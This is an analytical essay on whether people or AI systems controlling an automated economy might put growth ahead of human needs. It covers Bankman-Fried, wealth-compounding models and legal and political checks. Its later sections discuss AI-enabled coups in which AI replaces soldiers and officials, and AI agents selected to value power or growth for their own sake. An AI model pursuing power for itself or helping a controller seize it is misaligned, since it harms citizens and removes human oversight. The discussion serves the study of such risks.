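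In *The Technological Republic*, Palantir's chief executive Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska object to what talented people make, and much less to what ordinary people use. They also hold that the public will forgive its elite only if the elite delivers economic growth and security. A leader could drop this commitment to public prosperity and keep the rest of the argument, as Soviet planners did when they favoured machine-making over cloth. Palantir earns roughly half its revenue from governments, many of them buying for armies and police forces, so the argument also helps to sell its products. Karp and two of the other founders can together hold just under half the votes in the company.

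### Longtermists in and around the laboratories

Longtermists have had an influence on AI companies out of proportion to their numbers. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and gained a seat on its board. Several of Anthropic's founders had friends or colleagues in effective altruism, and its early investors included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to work on existential risk. Holden Karnofsky, who warned effective altruists about the dangers of maximizing, joined Anthropic in 2025.

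Their most visible attempt to use power came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board, two of whose members had ties to effective altruism, dismissed Altman because it could no longer trust him to be candid. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board members who dismissed him did not claim to be acting for future generations. They lost because the people who ran the company could walk out, which AIs doing the same jobs could not do.

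Anthropic's leaders now play down the company's connection with effective altruism. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes benefits he hopes AI will bring, mostly to people alive now or soon, such as cures for nearly all infectious disease, longer lives and rapid growth in poor countries. The company's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. They may not keep that promise, and any money they gave to reduce existential risk would do little to meet present material needs such as heating. Still, none of them has argued publicly that people alive now should go without for the sake of the far future.

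The conflict is likely to appear first in smaller choices, such as whether a laboratory spends a billion dollars on safety research or on cheap medical advice for poor countries. Someone who follows Greaves and MacAskill's argument will usually choose the research. That choice is defensible, and most donors make a similar one every year, but it becomes harder to defend if the laboratory owns most of what people need to live.

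### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, is the best-known professed maximizer to have had power over other people's money. He had planned since university to earn as much as possible and give it away. In 2020 he wrote that most people should make modest bets because each extra dollar is worth less to them, but that he could bet much more because his preferences were "closer to linear". He reasoned that the world has so many problems that the last billion dollars does nearly as much good as the first.

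In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried whether he would keep playing a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the Earth's population or its value and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided that the new worlds were really separate and equally valuable. Each round raises the expected value by 2 per cent, so after 20 rounds it has risen by about half. By then there is about one chance in 700,000 that anything is left, and if anything is, it is worth about a million times as much as at the start.

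Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their deposits and found that more than $8 billion was missing. Much of it had gone to his trading firm, Alameda Research. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

People disagree about how much Sam Bankman-Fried's beliefs had to do with his fraud. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not fit that framework. She also said he would have accepted a coin toss that might destroy the world, as long as the other side made it more than twice as good. The judge cited that remark when he explained why Bankman-Fried might offend again. The spending also suggests that he wanted more than personal luxury.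 FTX's charitable fund had committed about $130 million in grants by mid-2022, much of it for longtermist work, and FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic.

The case that Bankman-Fried committed ordinary fraud is at least as strong as the case that his philosophy drove him. Prosecutors described a greedy man who gambled with other people's money and lied so he could continue. FTX spent about $250 million on property in the Bahamas, and Bankman-Fried put more than $100 million of customers' money into American politics. A few days after the collapse, a journalist asked him in private messages whether his talk about ethics had mostly been a front, and he agreed that a lot of it had been. He later said he had meant only the public relations side of business. Other financiers have taken customers' deposits without any philosophy, and FTX had almost no independent oversight to stop him.

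Both explanations could be true. Greed, or the wish to win, might explain why Bankman-Fried first took the money, while his philosophy gave him no reason to stop. If losing everything is only as bad as doubling it is good, a gambler who is behind should keep gambling. He treated his customers' savings as a resource for his own project without asking them, and he ran out of money only because they could ask for it back. But as far as anyone knows, he did not treat their consumption as waste. He expected to pay them back, and the estate's later recoveries mean that most will receive more than their balances were worth on the day FTX failed.

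### How common are linear values?

Few people hold the kind of view that Bankman-Fried described. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about three in ten accepted or leaned toward consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. Total utilitarianism is only one of those theories. In the effective altruism community's 2019 survey, about seven in ten identified with utilitarianism, a much larger share than among philosophers. That doesn't settle their views on population ethics, however, since a utilitarian can care only about people who will exist anyway.

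The public's views only partly match total utilitarianism. *Population Ethical Intuitions* (2022), by Lucius Caviola and colleagues, reports nine experiments with 5,776 people. Most participants judged it good to add a happy person and bad to add an unhappy one, as total utilitarianism does. But they wanted more than one happy person to make up for each unhappy one, and they cared about average wellbeing as well as the total. Some even preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers suffered slightly less than everyone else. When prompted to reflect, participants gave the total more weight.

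In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare peace, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Bostrom thinks the difference between the last two is far greater than the difference between the first two, because only extinction ends humanity's future. Fewer than a quarter of ordinary participants agreed. The share rose sharply when the researchers told participants that survivors would have a very long and very good future. A large majority of people already working to reduce existential risk agreed without being told this.

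Many people will say that additional happy lives are good, and reminding them how large the future could be strengthens that view. But they can hold it without wanting more lives above everything else, or thinking that people alive today should go without heating so that more can be born. The participants were also answering questionnaires about imaginary worlds, so they didn't have to give anything up for their answers.

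Billionaires give away about 6 per cent of their investment income, according to Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. That share would probably be far higher if most billionaires valued doing good linearly. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning research group, found that 32 of the 57 Americans who signed the Giving Pledge in 2010 were still billionaires, and that the combined wealth of those 32 had nearly quadrupled. All 57 had promised to give away at least half their wealth, though they may do so when they die.

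A low rate of giving suggests that linear altruism is rare, but is weak evidence about linear values in general. Someone who wanted her company to grow without limit would keep her money invested rather than give it away, and so would a longtermist waiting for better chances to do good.

The rarity of such views would not be enough protection if many people might come to control AI. If 20 people had a serious chance of it, and they were a random sample of a population in which one person in a hundred holds a linear goal above everything else, there would be an 18 per cent chance that at least one of them held such a goal. If the figure were one in twenty, the chance would be 64 per cent. Nobody knows how many people have a serious chance or how common such goals are, and founders are not a random sample. Building a very large company takes years of putting one aim ahead of family, comfort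 and rest, which probably selects for people who are hard to satisfy. It also takes the trust of customers and investors, which may screen out some of the most extreme.

Nobody has surveyed the people who run AI companies or own most of their shares about population ethics. Nor has anyone measured whether people who call additional lives good would take food or heating from others to create them, or whether their answers would change if they had the power to do so. The record of past rulers can't settle this, because all of them needed their subjects. Musk, Altman and Bezos still need workers and customers too, so they would treat them much the same now whether or not they cared about them.

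## Would groups that refuse to consume outgrow the rest?

Few people put a linear goal above everything else, but how fast their wealth grows may matter more than their number. The wealth of a group that reinvests everything it earns grows faster than that of a group that spends part of its income on living. Even a group that started small could eventually own nearly everything this way, without persuading or robbing anyone.

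### Two groups with the same return

Suppose two groups each own half of an automated economy where capital earns 20 per cent a year. The savers reinvest all their return, so their wealth grows at 20 per cent. The spenders reinvest four-fifths and use the rest for homes, food and holidays, so theirs grows at 16 per cent. If both reinvest continuously, the savers own 90 per cent of the economy after about 55 years. At a return of 100 per cent, the groups grow at 100 and 80 per cent, and the savers reach a 90 per cent share in about 11 years. Reinvesting only once a year slows both groups, but slows the savers more.

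| Savers' share at the start | Return | Years until savers own 90%, reinvesting continuously | Reinvesting once a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 55 | 65 |
| 50% | 100% | 11 | 21 |
| 1% | 20% | 170 | 200 |
| 1% | 100% | 34 | 64 |

After 55 years at a 20 per cent return, the spenders are about 6,600 times as rich as they were and consume 6,600 times as much. But they lose influence if whoever owns the most controls armies and governments.

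Matter and energy are limited, so growth must eventually stop, and the final division of wealth depends on how much growth is possible before then. The Sun's output is roughly 20 trillion times the power humanity uses now. If the savers' wealth grew by that factor, the spenders would own about 0.2 per cent of the total, whatever the rate of return. If the spenders reinvested 95 per cent of their return instead of 80, they would own about 18 per cent.

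The 11-year figure is the least realistic, because it is based on the assumption that people who earn 100 per cent a year still spend a fifth of it. Under the saving rule economists derive from Ramsey, people save a larger share when returns are higher. If two groups differ only in their discount rates, by 3 percentage points a year, and *η* is 1 for both, their growth rates differ by 3 points at any return. The more patient group would then take about 73 years to grow from half of the economy to 90 per cent.

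### Why savers don't already own everything

In his 1928 paper, Ramsey conjectured that if families differed in patience, society would divide into two classes, with the thrifty at bliss and everyone else at subsistence. As families save, extra capital earns less and the interest rate falls. Eventually the rate no longer rewards the impatient families for waiting, and they begin to spend their savings. The most patient family keeps saving until it owns all the capital. The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980 for households that cannot borrow against future earnings. In his model the impatient households own no capital and live on their wages.

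The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that wages have also kept savers from pulling away. In their example, hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them, and hands gain value when there are plenty of hammers. People who piled up capital therefore lowered their own returns and raised other people's pay. China's falling returns on new credit are a mild form of the same problem.

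Full automation would remove this brake, because machines could then operate the additional machines. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep rising until the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors control all the galaxies. The rich also tend to save more and earn higher returns than the poor, so the gap would grow faster than in the example, where everyone earns the same return.

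Trammell has since qualified this forecast. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he points out that some goods are "human-intrinsic", meaning that buyers are paying partly for the human work. Even if robots could play just as well, for example, human musicians could earn a living in an automated economy as long as rich people wanted to hear them. But a maximizer who reinvests everything buys no concert tickets, so this kind of work would pay less as maximizers came to hold more of the wealth.

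Wars and spendthrift heirs have also broken up fortunes. An heir would have less opportunity to squander a fortune if AI systems managed it under instructions he couldn't change.

### A race between settlers

The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known argument that competition would favour expansion for its own sake. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models ships that land at a star, build a colony and launch more ships. In the model, nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled systems, so whoever reaches a system first gets it.

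Suppose that colonies at the front of this wave each produced, on average, two ships that survived to found new colonies. Some colonists could launch earlier, or build fewer and faster ships, and still leave at least one successor. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. Others could overtake them in the same way, until each colony at the front left just one successor on average and could not gain any more speed. Colonists who stayed to enjoy a star would be far behind, however many had wanted to do so at the start.

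The winners in Hanson's model would disappoint Bostrom, because they use up the resources that support fast growth and leave untouched those that are slower to exploit. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves the thick trunks standing. Settlers left behind hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilizations.

Hanson applies the result only far from the starting point, after the process has run for a long time, and only if colonists' values vary enough that some suit the race. He allows that the first colonists may want something quite different. In two cases he can solve, settlers with the winning preferences wait to launch until growth at home has slowed, so they would spend the early years building industry around their own star.

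Longer journeys would weaken the effect, because selection would have fewer generations to act on. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's short hops, which involve many generations, with Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to send probes straight from the Sun to distant galaxies, which involves only a few. But Armstrong and Sandberg did not design their plan for maximum speed, and competition within a civilization might lead it to choose other strategies.

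### Can kinder groups keep up?

A group with good aims could copy the savers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this possibility, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. In an example from his talk *Can goodness compete?* (Carlsmith, 2025), a utilitarian competes with an agent that wants only paperclips. The utilitarian has no handicap, because both gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they finally make.

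Forethought makes a more hopeful version of this argument. People who care impartially about others have reason to save more, because their money can help more people later, and they may also have more children. Over a long period, patient altruists could come to own more than impatient, selfish people. But Forethought warns that selection would favour any patient view, including a selfish one that doesn't discount the future or a misguided ideology.

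However, a patient altruist who keeps up with the savers by consuming nothing leaves the city's homes as cold this winter as a paperclip maximizer would. She helps people only once she starts to spend, which may be long after the residents have died.

She can do better by supporting a fixed number of people at a fixed standard, since a fixed upkeep delays her growth only once. If the spenders in the first example never raised their consumption above its starting level, their share of the total wealth would settle at about 44 per cent. Competition by growth alone would therefore eliminate groups whose consumption or population always rises in step with their wealth, but not groups that keep today's population comfortable.

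Carlsmith doubts that good values can always keep up. He lists several possible handicaps, including refusing to lie or cheat and having to protect frail biological humans. Protecting humans could be a greater handicap in a war than in a growth race, since an enemy without people has no cities to defend.

Carlsmith's hardest case is an agent he calls a "locust", which wants only to consume resources and spread as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a galaxy would let ships reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximizer would both rather keep the galaxy, so they could agree not to race. A locust wants to burn it, so it has no reason to agree. During the talk, Carlsmith came to regret the word because it implies a pest, and he suggested "power maximizer" instead. He doubts that a future dominated by these agents would be entirely worthless, since they would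 need to be highly intelligent and might be conscious.

The expansion of space limits what a slight advantage in speed can achieve. Over ten billion light years, a ship that is one part in a trillion slower falls behind by only a hundredth of a light year. Instructions to build pleasant societies after landing would add very little weight, so a kind civilization might lose almost nothing on the journey. Nobody yet knows whether burning galaxies would make ships noticeably faster, but if it did, a kind civilization would lose much more.

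### What could end the competition

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future" as one where competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Farming therefore spread across most of the world.

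Assadi names three things that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong cooperation among separate powers, or weapons and distances that favour defenders so heavily that a group can ignore its rivals. If each has an even chance of failing, given that the others have failed, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least one in eight. He does not recommend a figure, but argues that dismissing the possibility requires great confidence in at least one of the three.

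A single AI controller with no rivals would meet the first condition. Nobody could outgrow her, so she could spend half of everything on people without losing her position. Her own values would matter much more, because no rival could displace her for being generous or cruel. Assadi adds that advanced AI could keep a ruler's aims fixed, because software can correct errors in its copies and need not die. He warns that a world government might become a lasting global tyranny. Carlsmith is similarly uneasy about bans on fast-growing rivals, because such bans could suppress much more than locusts.

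Islanders in the Andamans kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them. A modern group would have to build its defences, and Assadi thinks its members might have to give up consumption now to be safe far in the future.

Early agreements on property could also stop selection before it had much effect. If people settled who owned each star before anyone could reach it, savers could gain more stars only by buying them, however much they reinvested. But impatient owners may sell, and Forethought notes that patient groups could gain control of the future much faster through such trades than by waiting for their savings to grow. Barring an owner from selling her share of the Sun's output would better protect her descendants, but it would also stop her from using the share to raise money in an emergency.

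Taxes can slow or stop this process, depending on how the government uses the money. If a government took half of both groups' returns in the first example and spent it on something else, the savers would need 110 years instead of 55 to own 90 per cent of the wealth. If it instead taxed all wealth at 4 per cent a year and gave half the money to each group to invest, the savers' share would stop rising at about 71 per cent. That limit holds only while the government can collect the tax from people who own most of the economy.

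### The first controllers and their successors

Compounding is too slow to determine who first controls advanced AI. In five years at a 20 per cent return, savers who began with half the economy would own 55 per cent of it, and savers who began with 1 per cent would own about 1.2 per cent. Founders gain that control by other means, such as starting early, attracting investors and engineers, obtaining chips and winning over governments.

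Competition among companies favours reinvestment even over a few years, whatever the reason for it. Most shareholders who go without dividends hope to spend the money later. A controller who withheld heating because a rival was about to overtake her might restore it after she had won, but one who valued growth for its own sake would have no reason to.

Selection could make that motive more common among later controllers if several of them kept competing. It would act on heirs, managers competing for larger budgets, and AI systems whose owners copy the highest earners. Carlsmith sees a steady pressure of this kind, since an agent that comes to value power or growth in itself may do better than one that wants them for something else. The pressure would be weak under one secure controller or firm limits on competition. In an automated economy with no such limits and returns of 100 per cent a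 year, savers who began with a hundredth of the wealth could own most of it within about 25 years, while many of the first controllers were still alive.

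## What could stop a controller from acting on such views?

Voters, judges, business partners, soldiers and foreign governments have stopped powerful people in the past. Lawyers and AI companies have recently proposed new restraints that would be written into contracts or built into AI systems. Automation would weaken many of the older restraints, because they depend on rulers and employers needing people.

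### What voters get

Workers earn more in democracies than in dictatorships of similar income and productivity. Rodrik (1999), in *Democracies Pay Higher Wages*, found this in manufacturing wages, both across countries and within the same countries over time. He estimated that if a country like Mexico became as democratic as the United States, average wages there would rise by 10 to 40 per cent. Political competition and participation seemed to explain most of the effect. Countries that become democratic usually change in other ways too, so democracy may not account for the whole increase.

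Later studies examined the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. Guerriero's *Democracy and the labor share of income* (2019) covers 112 countries between 1970 and 2015 and finds that the share is larger in democracies. Alvarez Barreno's unfinished working paper, *Do Democracies Pay Higher Wages?* (2025), tries to isolate the effect of democracy by comparing the years before and after a country gave every adult the vote. Before the reform, the labour share followed the same path in countries about to extend the vote as in those that had not yet done so. It rose clearly from about the fifth year after the reform and was 3 to 6 percentage points higher after ten to twenty years. For workers who had been receiving half of national income, that is a gain of 6 to 12 per cent. Guerriero's estimate for a complete change from dictatorship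 to democracy is far larger, at 14 to 34 points, probably in part because comparisons between countries also pick up other differences between them.

Elections alone do not seem to be enough. Singapore and Taiwan had similar average scores for electoral democracy between 1960 and 2019, but workers received 43 per cent of income in Singapore and 73 per cent in Taiwan, where people took a much larger part in politics and civil society. Rwanda does not fit the theory well, since it scores low on democracy but has a labour share of 76 per cent. Many Rwandans work their own small farms, which may explain the figure better than politics does.

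Alvarez Barreno describes two ways democracy could raise the labour share. First, the typical voter earns less than the average income, so she gains from taxing the rich and votes for it. Second, people who are free to organise can bargain by forming unions and striking. He thinks bargaining matters more than voting. If he is right, full automation would remove most of democracy's effect on the labour share.

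Voting should in principle become a stronger check when most people have neither wages nor capital, because nearly all of them would gain from taxing the few who own the machines. But the government must still count the votes honestly and be able to collect taxes from people who own most of the economy. No country has tested this, because every democracy so far has also needed its citizens' work.

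### Towers and long-term plans

Voters also seem to restrain spending on monuments. Gjerløw and Knutsen (2019), in *Leaders, Private Interests, and Socially Wasteful Projects*, studied more than 150 countries and 4,704 skyscrapers over 150 metres tall built since 1900. They found that countries built more skyscrapers after becoming more autocratic. The result holds after allowing for income, oil wealth and population. It also holds when they compare each country only with itself at other times, so a national fondness for towers doesn't explain it. The Week's *Towering ambition* reported from an earlier version of the study that the least free states built 1.6 more skyscrapers a year than strong democracies.

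In a summary for Good Authority, a political science website, Gjerløw and Knutsen report that autocracies also build taller sections above the highest occupied floor, which serve mainly to add height. At the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, this section makes up 244 of the building's 828 metres. Democracies build more skyscrapers as they urbanize and incomes rise, but mostly rural autocracies build about as many as urban ones.

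Open and critical media explained part of the difference between regimes in skyscraper building, while strong legislatures seemed to explain none of it. This is mildly encouraging for an automated economy, because journalists can expose a wasteful project even if nobody needs their readers' labour. But exposure deters only leaders who can lose something by it, usually an election. Skyscrapers are a small part of public spending, and private developers build many of them, so they are better evidence of what unaccountable leaders like than of how much those leaders take from their citizens.

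A maximizer could reply that voters are short-sighted. Gjerløw and Knutsen acknowledge that autocracies invest more in physical capital than democracies, and that many scholars credit East Asia's rapid growth partly to governments that could raise saving rates without worrying about voters. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (2025) tests another explanation, that such governments care more about the future. It scores more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019 on "long-term benevolence", judged by development outcomes broader than growth. Democracies score higher on average, and a democracy is at least as likely as an autocracy to reach or exceed any given score. Growth rates vary more among autocracies, but the fastest growth probably came from regimes serving their own interests. This record would count against a controller who asked people to trust her with their consumption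 because she took the long view.

### When the public objects to the cost

Elected governments can also pursue grand projects against public opinion, as the United States did with its Moon programme. Polls collected by Launius (2003) in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* show that most Americans in the 1960s did not think Apollo was worth its cost, except in July 1969, when astronauts first landed on the Moon and 53 per cent thought it was. Between 45 and 60 per cent thought the government spent too much on space. In a 1965 Gallup poll, 39 per cent agreed that the country should do everything possible to be first on the Moon, regardless of cost. In an April 1970 Harris poll, according to The New Atlantis, 56 per cent said the landing had not been worth $4 billion a year for nine years.

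Launius warns that the wording of such questions affects the answers a good deal. Even so, the politicians plainly went ahead to beat the Soviet Union, not because the public demanded it. According to Scientific American, they continued even though Congress grew uneasy when NASA's budget passed $5 billion. Public doubts probably had more effect later. NASA's budget shrank after 1966, and in 1970 the agency cancelled the last three planned landings.

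Apollo cost about $4 billion a year, or $20 for each American, so it left nobody without heating, and voters had more pressing reasons to change their government. By 2019, 60 per cent of Americans thought the space programme's benefits justified its cost, according to AP-NORC's *Space Exploration* (2019). Most of the people who approved in 2019 had paid little or nothing towards Apollo, though a maximizer would take their approval as proof that later generations come to thank those who overrule the present one.

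In 2026, Americans began to object to data centres, which present something much closer to the choice between heating a city and building for the future. Data centres used 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in the United States in 2024, more than 4 per cent of the country's consumption, and forecasters expect them to use 426 by 2030. In Virginia they took about 26 per cent of the state's supply in 2023. Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) reports that the share of adults who think data centres are mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38 to 50 per cent between January and August. In the autumn, 58 per cent disliked political leaders who supported building data centres locally, and 9 per cent liked such leaders. That November, people in at least 38 jurisdictions voted to limit or ban data centres.

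Other polls also found more opposition than support. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported in May that seven in ten adults opposed a local AI data centre, and that 48 per cent of all adults were strongly opposed. In September, a New York Times and Siena poll of likely voters found 61 per cent against building data centres and 34 per cent in favour. However, TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) notes that few voters made the issue a priority. Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* attributes the protests to bills and noise rather than to dislike of AI. In Pew's survey, two-thirds of those whose energy costs had risen gave data centres as a reason, though more blamed utility companies seeking larger profits.

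Texas shows what such opposition can do. Developers there had asked the state's grid operator, ERCOT, to connect more than 1,800 projects, about nine in ten of them data centres. Together the projects would need more than 474 gigawatts, while the grid's record peak demand is a little over 90. Many of them will never be built, and The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that ERCOT provisionally gave its highest priority to 204. Those 204 would need 66 gigawatts, nearly three-quarters of the record peak.

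On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had earlier welcomed the industry, ordered an audit of data centres seeking grid connections. The same day, ERCOT, the state's grid operator, stopped approving power for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. Cobler (2026), in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, reported that ERCOT had already planned some audits, and that the order changed their timing and added requirements. In September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres. He lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* describes intense opposition from both Democrats and Republicans, but it is unclear how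 much the issue contributed to his defeat.

Texas resumed issuing environmental permits on 16 November, before ERCOT had published its findings, due on 10 December. SpaceX soon received one for a $24 billion data centre at its Starbase site, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. At the end of November there was still no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its own pause, so a developer could have a permit to build but no grid connection.

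Officials can refuse a permit or a grid connection whether or not a developer needs local workers, so automation alone would not weaken this check. But a developer can look for another state, install its own gas turbines, or put the computers in orbit, as SpaceX plans to. The check is strongest while a would-be controller still needs land and wires that belong to someone else. It also lets officials block a project but not make anyone supply electricity, so keeping a data centre off the grid leaves power for a city's homes only as long as the owner of the power stations is willing to sell it.

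### Partners, courts and soldiers

Co-founders and investors can restrain the person in charge of a company if they have the votes, but at SpaceX only Musk does. Even investors who have the votes usually want money for themselves. An investor who objected to a controller's spending on a city on Mars would ask for a dividend and would have no reason to mention the city.

Courts can help small shareholders. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine shares in Tesla, Musk's car company, challenged the pay award it gave Musk in 2018. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled the award, then worth about $56 billion. Tesla's shareholders voted to move its legal home to Texas, and in December 2025 Delaware's Supreme Court restored the award. Texas law now lets a company require a shareholder to own as much as 3 per cent of it before suing on its behalf. Tesla has adopted the 3 per cent requirement, which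 would be a $30 billion holding at a company worth $1 trillion.

Judges have sometimes ordered governments to provide necessities. In 2002 South Africa's Constitutional Court ordered the government to make nevirapine, a drug that reduces the risk of mothers passing HIV to their babies at birth, available wherever doctors thought it necessary. The manufacturer had offered the drug free for five years, but the government doubted its safety and wanted to study it first, so it restricted the drug to a small number of test sites. Campaigners sued under the constitution's right to health care. This resembles the case of a controller who withholds something cheap. But South Africa's constitution is unusual in giving people such rights, which bind the state much more firmly than a private owner, and the order worked only because officials eventually obeyed it.

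Soldiers and officials have often stopped obeying their rulers as a regime neared its end. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference largely to the greater size of peaceful movements. A large crowd is more likely to include relatives and neighbours of soldiers and officials, who may then refuse to act against it, as Ceaușescu's soldiers eventually did.

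Automation threatens this check most directly, because machines have no relatives among the people they are ordered to suppress. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that a small group could use AI to replace the soldiers and civil servants whose cooperation every past coup has needed. They recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no system is loyal to one person. These measures would preserve the possibility of refusing orders to harm citizens.

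Foreign governments have a different kind of leverage. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and one in the Netherlands, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. An AI controller in the United States or China therefore depends on people she doesn't govern, at least until her own factories can replace them. But foreign governments rarely use such leverage to raise another population's living standards, and trade sanctions often hurt ordinary people first. In 2005 members of the United Nations accepted a responsibility to protect people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. That responsibility doesn't cover leaving people poor or cold. Five countries, including the United States and China, can also veto any action by the Security Council.

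### Promises to share

Some proposals would bind AI companies to share their wealth before they have it, when they give up little by promising. In *The Windfall Clause*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) suggested that companies commit to giving away a rising share of any profits that are enormous relative to the world economy. In one illustration, a company gives nothing from profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of everything above. In a $100 trillion economy, a company that earned $2 trillion would pay about $209 billion, or $25 for each person alive. It would have to earn about $14 trillion to cover the $4 trillion cost of everyone's basics in Forethought's example.

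O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company could make the clause legally binding, so that anyone named in the contract could sue the company. No leading AI company is known to have signed such a clause. Because the clause is based on profits, a maximizer who spends her income on research and expansion may report very little profit and so owe very little, even while her economy grows as fast as she can make it.

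When OpenAI began raising private money in 2019, its first investors accepted a cap on their returns of 100 times what they put in. Anything beyond that was to go to the non-profit organisation that controlled the company. The cap was generous, but it would have mattered if the company came to own much of the economy.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its cap on investors' returns with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth some $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the company's value rises enormously over 15 years. Later share sales may have diluted its stake. Whether the public is better off depends on how much the company grows. A quarter of the shares is worth more than a claim on returns above the cap if the company succeeds only moderately and never reaches it, but the old arrangement would have given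 the non-profit nearly everything in the case of extreme growth.

OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's directors, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California can go to court if it neglects its charitable purpose. OpenAI also had to satisfy them before it could restructure, and they obtained safety commitments in return. Public officials outside the company therefore have real power. But the foundation's purpose is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and a board could pursue that through medical research or protection against AI risks without paying for people's everyday needs, such as heating. The foundation's first announced plan, worth $25 billion, covers those two fields.

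OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are now both public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Only shareholders can sue the directors for getting the balance wrong, so residents who lose their heating can't. The shareholders who sue need at least 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth at a listed company if that is less. Shareholders can also end the status with a majority of the votes. Musk's xAI gave it up in 2024, and the public learned of this only the following year. Anthropic also has a trust whose members have no financial stake and choose most of its board, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the members' agreement.

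The White House accord that Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed in September 2026 is weaker still. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. All concern how companies supervise their own systems, and none would give anyone a share of the proceeds.

Public ownership would give people a claim that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, with no work requirement, from a fund that invests part of the state's oil income. In 2016, when oil revenue fell, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money, and residents received $1,022 each instead of roughly $2,000. The state's Supreme Court upheld the veto the next year, ruling that legislators must approve the dividend annually like other spending.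 The state constitution protects the fund, but the payments still depend on politicians' approval each year.

Giving every citizen shares in AI companies, as Altman proposed in his 2021 essay, would give each person an individual claim on the companies' wealth. But shares pay dividends only when the people who control the company decide to issue them. If a maximizer ran the company, a citizen's share could double in value every year and still give her no money for food, unless she was allowed to sell it and could find a buyer.

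Ordinary utility law may protect the city better than any of these schemes. In most of the United States, an electricity company with a local monopoly must serve every paying household in its area, and many states forbid it to disconnect even nonpaying customers in dangerously cold weather. State commissions enforce these rules with fines and can refuse to let a company abandon its customers. The rules don't depend on customers' value as workers, but they assume that customers have some income or that the company can recover its costs from others, and a legislature could repeal them.

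### Rules inside AI systems

If machines take over the jobs of soldiers and officials, they might also refuse bad orders, as people in those jobs sometimes do. Anthropic tries to instil this in its AI model, Claude. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters and tells it not to help anyone, including Anthropic itself, concentrate power illegitimately. It lists helping a group seize extreme military, economic or political control among the few things Claude must never do. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, also prohibit using them to erode participation in civic life.

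O'Keefe returned to the problem with three other lawyers in *Law-Following AI* (2025). A human official may refuse an illegal order because of conscience or fear of prison, but an AI agent built only to obey would have neither reason. They propose that developers design agents to refuse seriously illegal actions, and that governments be barred from using agents without this limit in sensitive work. Few other checks are designed for a world in which a controller doesn't need human cooperation.

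A law-abiding model gives the city only narrow protection, because withholding electricity is often legal. A controller who lawfully owns the power stations does not seize power by refusing to sell their output, and she breaks no rule unless a utility law requires her to sell it. An obedient, law-abiding model could therefore help her plan the shutdown. If she also controlled the legislature, she could change the laws that the models follow.

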